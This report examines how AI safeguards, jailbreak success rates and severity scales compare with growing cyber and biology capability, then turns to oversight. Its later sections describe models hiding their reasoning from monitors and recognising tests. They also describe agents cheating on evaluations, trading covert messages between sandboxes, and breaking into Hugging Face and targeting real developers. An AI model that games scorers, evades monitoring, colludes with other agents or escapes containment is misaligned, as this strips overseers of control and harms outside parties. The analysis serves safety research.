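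Results also change when an attacker keeps trying. Cisco, which sells security products for AI, tested 15 closed models with single messages and with longer conversations in which the attacker persisted. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18 percent of the time with single messages and 73 percent of the time in longer conversations. For Anthropic's models, the rate rose from the low single digits to between 11 and 16 percent. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a fairly high failure rate on single messages but the lowest rate in conversation, about 8 percent. A buyer who relied on the single-message test would therefore have ranked some of these models in the wrong order. Settings also affect the results. Switching on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem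 before answering, cut its failure rate in conversation roughly in half, from 88 percent.

In December 2026 Gray Swan began publishing results of this kind for many models at once in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker has separate benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse, each covering 54 models, and gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance was 1.4 percent for chemical weapons and 2.9 percent for biological ones. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, the chance was 5.7 percent for chemical weapons and 6.2 percent for biological ones.

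Even these low rates matter because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 2.9 percent chance, 50 attempts would succeed at least once 77 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Attackers learn as they go, which could raise it, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports that the chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure. But one leaked answer is much less useful than a universal jailbreak, which is what AISI looks for: a method that keeps working across the many requests a weapons project would involve. The 2.9 percent break rate doesn't measure how hard such a jailbreak is to find.

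The tracker also covers prompt injection, which is an attack on an AI agent through hidden instructions. According to iAfrica, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attacks, and Anthropic's models were close behind. The highest rate was 94.3 percent, for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from Nvidia. Argon's 2.3 percent isn't directly comparable to Astra's 2.9 percent on biological misuse, because Argon's rate is per 15 attacks and Astra's is per attempt. If the attacks were independent, Argon's rate would be about 0.16 percent per attack.

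The average success rate of attacks doesn't show how much success depends on the attacker. In a public competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the tested models. About 2.8 percent of the messages got past the safeguards, but all of these came from 1,179 people, roughly a quarter of the participants, who averaged more than 130 successful messages each. A developer worried about skilled attackers should care more about that quarter's results than about the average.

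Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it rates. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a profile in Forbes' Bosnian edition. Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for the public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose own model then performed worst on prompt injection, so there is no sign of favouritism there. Outsiders face a harder problem because Gray Swan keeps the test questions private, which stops developers from training on them but also makes the scores difficult to check.

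### How serious a jailbreak is

A jailbreak counts as a success whether it produces a rude poem or a working cyberweapon. This difference in severity mattered in 2026, when Amazon found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 and the US government responded by restricting exports of the model. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor, since much less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. At the time, there was no shared scale for rating the severity of a jailbreak.

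When Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale, it published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, with five levels from "informational" to "critical". In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, followed with its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cyber misuse. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026) describes it, assessors give a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

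- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist. A 3 means that the model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards.
- Capability scope is how many kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of deployment is how little work it takes to use.
- Ease of discovery is how readily an attacker could find it.

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most, because a jailbreak that provides no new capability poses little threat even if it's easy to use.

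This makes severity depend on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been rated severe. A jailbreak that made a model do the same thing today would be rated zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

A moving baseline is right for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it makes the ratings a poor guide to whether the world is getting safer. If a weakly protected model made a dangerous ability available to everyone, jailbreaks of better-protected models would score lower because they would add less to what attackers could already do. The ratings would then improve even though the danger had increased.

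It also matters who does the rating. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, FAR.AI's head, Gleave, and his co-authors write that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute how serious they are and decide alone how quickly to act. A common scale would help outsiders argue their case, even if the developers' own association, the Forum, wrote it. The Forum's scale is still a draft, open for comment until December 21, and the Forum advises against relying on it yet.

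### Testing with the safeguards switched off

Some testers get access that ordinary users don't have. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. OpenAI supplied the finished product, a version without the classifiers that screen for biological misuse, and a version with no biological safeguards at all. By comparing the three, SecureBio could test each layer of safeguards separately.

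SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a fault that no customer could have seen. In one test, on evading biosecurity screening, an early version of the model without classifiers rarely refused requests. The finished product refused them all, but only because its classifiers caught what the model would have answered. Anyone who got past the classifiers would have met almost no resistance on those requests. SecureBio told OpenAI, which sent a new version that refused every request in the test even with the classifiers off.

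Special access makes a test more informative, but it also makes the results harder to translate into real risk. A tester who can switch off one layer of safeguards at a time may find a weakness in hours that would take weeks for an outsider who sees only refusals. But SecureBio had less than three weeks between receiving the model and delivering its final report, while attackers are far more numerous and can keep trying for as long as the model is on the market. Nobody has worked out whether the testers' greater access outweighs the attackers' advantage in time and numbers.

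Test results can also go out of date quickly. SecureBio runs a separate tracker, BioTIER, which records how models respond to biological requests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that a model's score can change from one day to the next, which the group takes as evidence that developers keep adjusting a model's safeguards after release. A developer can therefore close a gap or open a new one within days of a test, and the published score will not reflect the change until somebody repeats the test.

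## Comparing safeguards with capability growth

Making models harder to jailbreak makes people safer only if the abilities that safeguards block aren't becoming dangerous even faster. The best figures on how fast these abilities are growing come from cybersecurity, because testers can check whether a model has solved a hacking task and measure the task's difficulty by the time a human expert would need.

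AISI tests models on a suite of tasks in which they have to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. It uses a model's success on tasks of different lengths to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes at an 80 percent success rate.

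In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI gives no third doubling time because it can't tell whether these two models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

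Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR, the nonprofit that developed the time-horizon method, measures software tasks more broadly. AISI fitted a trend to METR's data and found a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024.

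AISI's suite is running out of hard tasks. Only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it solved the sixth after AISI lifted the limit on the model's computing power. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test requires.

AISI has also built a harder test called "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before. Both networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. AISI doesn't know how well these abilities would carry over to real, defended networks.

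### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Models also do well on biology tests. On a set of open-ended questions from the UK AI Security Institute, people with PhDs scored 38 percent, and by 2025 the best models scored roughly 61 percent. Models also helped non-experts write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, compared with people who had only the internet.

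*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps novices follow laboratory protocols. Some of the 153 participants had an AI model, and the others had only the internet. The success rate was 5.2 percent with AI and 6.6 percent without.

If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people against five. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect, but with so few successes it can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. It's still much better than earlier hands-on studies, which had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks. AISI mentions internal studies in which novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But that may be because the keenest and most able participants also used the model most.

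In mid-2025, when the trial's models were current, a model could beat PhDs on a test without making a beginner noticeably better in the laboratory. That may no longer be true of the models of late 2026, and more benchmark scores wouldn't settle the question.

### How compute and cheating distort the figures

A model's measured ability depends on its test-time compute, the computing power it may use while working on a task. Testers count this in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. For its published cyber horizons, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results can be compared across models.

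This cap greatly understates what the models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising it to 50 million tokens lifts the best models' 80 percent horizon from about two hours to 14. Models need more tokens for tasks that take humans longer, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed "The Last Ones" on a budget under 30 million tokens.

The cap also affects the trend, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. For models released over the past year, growth looks about 60 percent faster with the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half. The estimate from the smaller budget may still be right for an attacker with little money, but as tokens get cheaper, more attackers will be able to afford the larger one.

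Cheating distorts results in the other direction. In AISI's cyber tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a system within set rules. All five models AISI checked sometimes broke the rules, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the machine that ran the test. Attempted cheating ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models didn't cheat more often.

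If testers miss a successful cheat, they credit the model with an ability it may not have. AISI staff read transcripts by hand to prevent this, and as far as they know, no successful cheat has inflated their published results. Asking the model is unreliable, because in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. A model's written reasoning doesn't always help either, since Claude Opus 4.7 produced none for 87 percent of its cheating actions.

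Cheating is one reason METR's time horizons have become hard to interpret. AISI says it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting a cheated run as a success makes the horizon too long, but counting it as a failure may make it too short, because the model might have solved the task honestly. The 4.2-month trend comes from earlier models and cannot safely be extended to a model whose horizon is in doubt.

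A tight compute cap makes models look weaker than they are, and undetected cheating makes them look stronger. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### The tempting sum

It is tempting to put safeguards in the same form as capabilities and see which doubles faster. The effort AISI's experts needed for a biological jailbreak rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. That is $\log_2 40 \approx 5.3$ doublings, so the doubling time is

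$$\frac{6 \text{ months}}{\log_2 40} \approx 1.1 \text{ months}$$

AI cyber capability doubles every 4.7 months, or perhaps somewhat faster. Safeguards appear to be improving at least three times as quickly, so they seem to have outpaced it.

But the 1.1-month doubling time comes from just two models, and an exponential curve can be drawn through any two rising points. If the trend continued for two more years, the seven hours of expert work would become 18 million hours, or about 2,000 years of continuous work. Yet in 2026, FAR.AI could still break Grok 4.5 by random search for about $58. AISI itself announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

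The calculation also compares safeguards in biology with capabilities in cyber. Biology is among the best-defended categories, and AISI has seen much less progress elsewhere. If the effort needed to bypass safeguards in a category stayed at 10 minutes, the doubling time would be infinite. The choice of category can therefore make safeguards appear far ahead of capabilities or far behind them.

Even with dozens of models and a single category, the comparison would fail. Both trends are in hours, but jailbreak tests measure how much work an attacker has to do, while time horizons measure how much work the model can do for the attacker. Doubling one therefore doesn't offset doubling the other. An attacker planning a three-month project won't give up just because the jailbreak takes 14 hours instead of seven. A longer time horizon may add little danger until a model can finish a whole network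 attack, and then add a great deal.

### Converting both trends into harm

The way out is to ask how much harm each change causes or prevents. In the simplest version, expected harm is

$$H = N \times b \times s \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of people who try to misuse a model, $b$ is the share who get past its safeguards, $s$ is the share of those who then succeed in causing harm, and $D$ is the average damage when they do.

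Suppose 1,000 people try to use an AI model to carry out an attack in the first year. If 6 percent get past the safeguards and 1 percent of those 60 succeed, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.6. A year later, stronger safeguards let only 2 percent through, but the new model is more helpful, and 3 percent of those 20 succeed. The expected number is still 0.6. If the more capable model also attracts 1,500 people instead of 1,000, the expected number rises to 0.9.

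The success rate $s$ is likely to rise as safeguards improve, because the people who still get through will tend to be the most skilled and persistent, who were more likely to succeed anyway. Multiplying the new, lower bypass rate by the old $s$ would therefore make the safeguards look more effective than they are.

A developer needs some way to estimate these quantities. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes one. Three of its six authors, including Davies, work at AISI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer has to show that the model adds less expected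 harm than a fixed threshold, which could be measured in deaths per year.

Experts on the threat write a set of requests that such a novice would need answered. A red team tries to get those answers out of the protected model, and the developer records how many each member has obtained over time. Answers score from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an unprotected model's). Instead of banning the testers' accounts, which would interrupt the test, the developer adds the time they would have lost to bans. It learns how much to add from another team that tries to get around its identity checks.

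The developer then estimates the yearly risk:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ is the damage from a successful one, and $p(t)$ is the chance that a novice who invests time $t$ succeeds. The function $f(t)$ describes how much time novices are willing to invest. The developer calculates $R$ for a world without the model and for a world with the protected model. The difference is the harm the model adds.

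Safeguards enter through $p(t)$. In the simplest reading, a novice who gets past them receives the same help as from an unprotected model, but later:

$$p_{\text{protected}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unprotected}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

A novice makes $Q$ requests per day, so $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days without safeguards. The red team's results give $E(r)$, the extra time spent evading the safeguards.

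In a hypothetical example, a novice planning an attack needs 60 answers from an AI model and asks for three a day, so the project takes 20 days and then has a 10 percent chance of success. Twenty people a year make an attempt, and ten of them would keep going for 20 days. Without safeguards, an average of one attack a year succeeds. Safeguards that take 40 days to evade extend the project to 60 days. Only two people persist that long, so the average falls to 0.2 successful attacks a year. If 0.05 a year would have succeeded without any AI, the model with safeguards adds 0.15.

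Then the developer releases a model whose answers raise the chance of success from 10 to 50 percent. With the same safeguards, the average rises to one attack a year, the same as with the old model and no safeguards.

The example also shows how little difference a 40-fold improvement might make. If a novice needed seven hours to find a universal jailbreak instead of 10 minutes, the project would take about 21 days rather than 20, and hardly anyone would give up. AISI expects novices to need far longer than its experts, so the real effect could be much larger. But the effect depends on how long attackers are willing to keep trying, which a jailbreak test doesn't measure.

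Clymer and colleagues also have the red team keep working after release, and they give the developer one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access, which must happen before the estimated risk crosses the threshold. They simulate the worst case, in which somebody publishes a universal jailbreak and the safeguards stop working overnight. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices still need time to carry out their projects, so a one-month response is fast enough. It would be too slow for attacks that take only a few days.

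This is the best available method because it measures safeguards and capabilities in the same unit. It can also account for society's defences, such as better vaccines, which reduce the damage from a successful attack, and patched software, which makes success less likely. But most of the inputs are expert guesses. Nobody has good data on how many people attempt such attacks or how long they persist. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and admit that some of its assumptions are false. They recommend choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms.

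The method also covers only novices using one developer's model. It does not cover skilled groups, or novices who give up on a well-protected model and switch to a less protected one.

### When a safety score measures capability

Some safety benchmarks largely measure capability, so simply checking whether safety scores rise as fast as capability scores can be misleading. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title word to mean presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

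Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination captured about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and zero means they are unrelated.

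Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7 percent correlation with capability. The correlation was 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40 percent as low. Anyone who used MT-Bench to track safety would find that safety keeps pace with capability, because the test mostly measures capability.

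However, both of these tests reward answers that people like, and people like competent answers. The result is less damaging for tests of whether a model helps with weapons. Later work has also found that the same answers can look like safetywashing under one scoring method but not another. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a preprint by independent researchers, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models through four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of these, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what an agent did and decide whether each was safe. Under one scoring method, the results correlated strongly with general knowledge (0.71). When the score counted only how often a model correctly recognised harmless records, the correlation was 0.16.

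A worse problem with R-Judge's main score, F1, is that a program that always answers "unsafe" can outscore models with some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. About 53 percent of the records are unsafe, so this program catches every unsafe record and is right about 53 percent of the time. F1 combines those two figures, giving the program 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested.

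The benchmarks also rank models' safety differently. Of the 18 models that completed three of them, the small Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish refusing a task from failing at it, so a weak model may look safe because it can't complete the task. This is the reverse of safetywashing, since making such a model more capable would lower its safety score. In fictional scenarios that gave models a chance to blackmail someone or leak information, the more knowledgeable models did tend to behave worse.

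These comparisons are easy to misread because the samples are small. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm with seven models, which looked like a clear trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. They ran each model only once per benchmark, so some of their other correlations may also disappear with more data.

The original warning still holds in a narrower form. Some safety scores mostly track capability, and nobody can tell which ones without checking. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together, and reports that safety training made agents less vulnerable than expected from general progress. This result agrees with AISI's finding that capability explains little of a model's resistance to attack.

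Even a benchmark that is independent of capability may be a poor measure of harm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that the 40 benchmarks it examined rarely weight failures by severity, so a trivial lapse can count as much as a catastrophic one. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), people who build safety benchmarks hoped that others would use their work to measure progress and hold developers to account, but they often didn't know whether anyone used it.

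### The 45-degree law

*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes that AI development should follow the diagonal on a chart with capability on one axis and safety on the other. In *R²AI* (2025), Sun, Wang and colleagues explain that short dips below the diagonal are tolerable but lasting ones raise the risk of catastrophe, while staying above it may hold back innovation needlessly. Their chart of leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, shows higher scores for capability than for safety, and they conclude that safety has "lagged far behind".

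A chart of safety scores against capability scores can't show whether safeguards are keeping pace with capabilities. Using the diagonal as the dividing line assumes that one point of safety balances one point of capability, and there is no reason why it should. For example, a model that scores 80 on capability and 60 on safety falls below the line. If an easier safety test gave the same model a score of 85, it would be above the line without having changed. A capability test hard enough to bring its score below 60 would have the same effect. A model's position relative to the line therefore depends partly on which tests are chosen and how their makers set the scales.

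The 45-degree law is harmless enough as a slogan for developing safety and capability together, but it has no basis yet as a measurement. A 45-degree line is meaningful on a map with kilometres on both axes, but not on a chart of height against weight, where the angle changes if you switch from kilograms to pounds. Drawing a meaningful diagonal on the AI chart would require knowing how much extra safety makes up for a given gain in capability, which is what the safety case is meant to work out. The paper that proposed the law left empirical validation to future work.

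### What a yearly measurement would need

A useful yearly figure would compare capabilities and safeguards for one kind of harm and one kind of attacker, such as a novice with $30,000 and three months. To measure capability, testers would switch off the safeguards, try several compute budgets and check the transcripts for cheating. They would then turn the safeguards back on and measure how long this attacker would take to get the same help.

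Because red teams learn from one year to the next, testers would also have to attack the previous year's models again with the new methods. They would need to include poorly protected and open-weight models, and to run new trials with human participants instead of guessing how much a model's answers help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* came out in February 2026, by which time AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber capability had fallen to 4.7 months. If a trial takes more than a year, its results will be about models that people have stopped using.

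The comparison should give a range of estimates for the change in expected harm. If that range runs from a halving to a tripling, it is unclear whether safeguards kept up.

Independent testers are poorly placed to keep up with new models. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some say they now get days with a new model before its release, where they used to get weeks. They often share one rate-limited connection with other testers and soon reach its limits. Harder tests also cost more. EquiStamp, a testing company, was asked for a tougher cyber benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

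Developers give testers access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short deadlines and limited access to this dependence. A yearly measurement would need guaranteed access at every major developer, since a company that expected a bad result could otherwise decline to take part.

Waiting to test models until they are finished may also be too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should start testing a model while it is still in training, because a misaligned model can do damage before release. When he made the argument, OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

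## Keeping oversight ahead of the models themselves

Overseeing a model's own behaviour can get harder as the model becomes more capable, because the abilities that need watching can also help it escape its overseers. Customers want a model that finds software flaws, but the same skill could get it out of a closed test environment. A model that understands its situation better is also more likely to notice a test. Monitoring that a developer never changed could therefore become less effective with every new model. Misuse is different because the attackers are outside the model, and a more capable model doesn't automatically make them better at getting past its safeguards.

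*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), an AISI report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, identifies more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate but doesn't claim that it is failing now. According to UK AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, existing methods largely work well on today's systems. But they depend on features that today's models happen to have, such as reasoning in text that people can read, and later models may lack those features.

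### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers use AI models to scan another model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, for signs of cheating or sabotage. Taylor and colleagues call the chain of thought the most informative signal monitors currently have. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and has more control over what its reasoning contains. Forkast reports that the score for this kind of control rose from 16.1 percent for Sol to 60.9 percent for Astra.

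Most of OpenAI's evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, so that evidence shows what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI also found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and it thinks evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Still, according to Transformer, OpenAI admitted in Astra's system card, its report on the model's safety tests, that it would probably not catch the model covertly underperforming. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to system card passages quoted by the blogger Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

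Future designs could make a model's reasoning unreadable. Astra reportedly uses a "looped" design, which lets a model do more of its thinking internally before it writes anything. Forkast attributes Astra's less legible reasoning to this design. The safety experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were more worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. The experts in AISI's report disagree about whether such designs will become dominant.

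The alternatives are less mature. Developers can monitor a model's actions alone, but Taylor and colleagues consider this sufficient only when the harm is obvious from the action. Developers can also examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while working. Some already use simple detectors based on these activations in their products, but the more advanced methods aren't ready for safety-critical use.

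### Tests that a model recognises

Apollo Research tested Astra before release and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the model so often recognised tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and scored about the same on most alignment tests. Zvi takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve.

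Short tests can also miss behaviour that takes time to appear. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely as an agent. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute argues that developers should rely less on pre-release tests and more on gradual deployment and live monitoring.

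But models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. In the most serious incident of 2026, the agents knew that OpenAI was scoring them and spent days trying to fool the scorer.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each of which requires an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It ran the agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

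Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, and many that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another in a software service that the sandboxes shared.

OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and the safety research group Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and that about 1,200 of them used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents took charge and assigned work to others.

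The agents also reached the open internet. Between July 10 and 13, about 700 agents used exposed login details and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

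Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the strings, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved any score. In explaining the attack, OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions to copy.

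Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to join. One agent that had objected went ahead after another, which had no authority to approve anything, posted "GO" on the board.

### Missed warnings and new controls

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a similar board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 4, the agents' heavy use crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also wiped the board, and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day, the agents had a new board. OpenAI next detected suspicious activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in, and linked the two the next day. By then, agents had also gained administrator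 access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Human judgement therefore failed along with containment. OpenAI might still have caught the agents by reading their reasoning, but it wasn't running its reasoning monitors on these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved its monitors after learning what the agents had done, but it is believable because the agents discussed their plans so openly. A model that wrote down less of its reasoning, as Astra does, would be harder to catch this way.

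Training was part of the cause. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch, and that both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also increased.

OpenAI has since made its sandboxes more isolated and restricted their internet access. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is a false alarm; otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It stopped work on the research model and paused some other training.

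These changes address the failures OpenAI found, but the researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) don't think better security alone will prevent similar incidents. A sandbox that contained last year's models may have a flaw that only a model better at hacking would find, and ExploitGym measures how well models can hack. OpenAI plans to use its own models to search for such flaws first.

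The investigation also showed how hard it has become for people to review what agents do. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### AISI's own incident

Two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, AISI lost control of agents too. It was testing seven models on simulated corporate networks, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Investigators found 19 such actions in ten of the 122 test runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which at one point tried to manipulate a real programmer, took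 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633*.

AISI first treated the incident as a security problem and described changes to its test environment on October 1. On October 23 it published a second analysis, which treats the incident as an alignment failure. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises the second analysis as examining why Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its targets through software they rely on) and the lessons for oversight. Both approaches are necessary because better containment limits what a model can reach, but a model that keeps looking for a way out will test every weakness in that containment.

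In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. The danger was that the model would mistake the real world for a test and do things it might otherwise have avoided, rather than that it would recognise a test.

### Evidence that behaviour is improving

Some newer models misbehave less. In OpenAI's simulations of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs in tests where it couldn't complete the task otherwise.

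Gray Swan's tracker compares models from different developers on reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without really doing the task. iAfrica gives these rates across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

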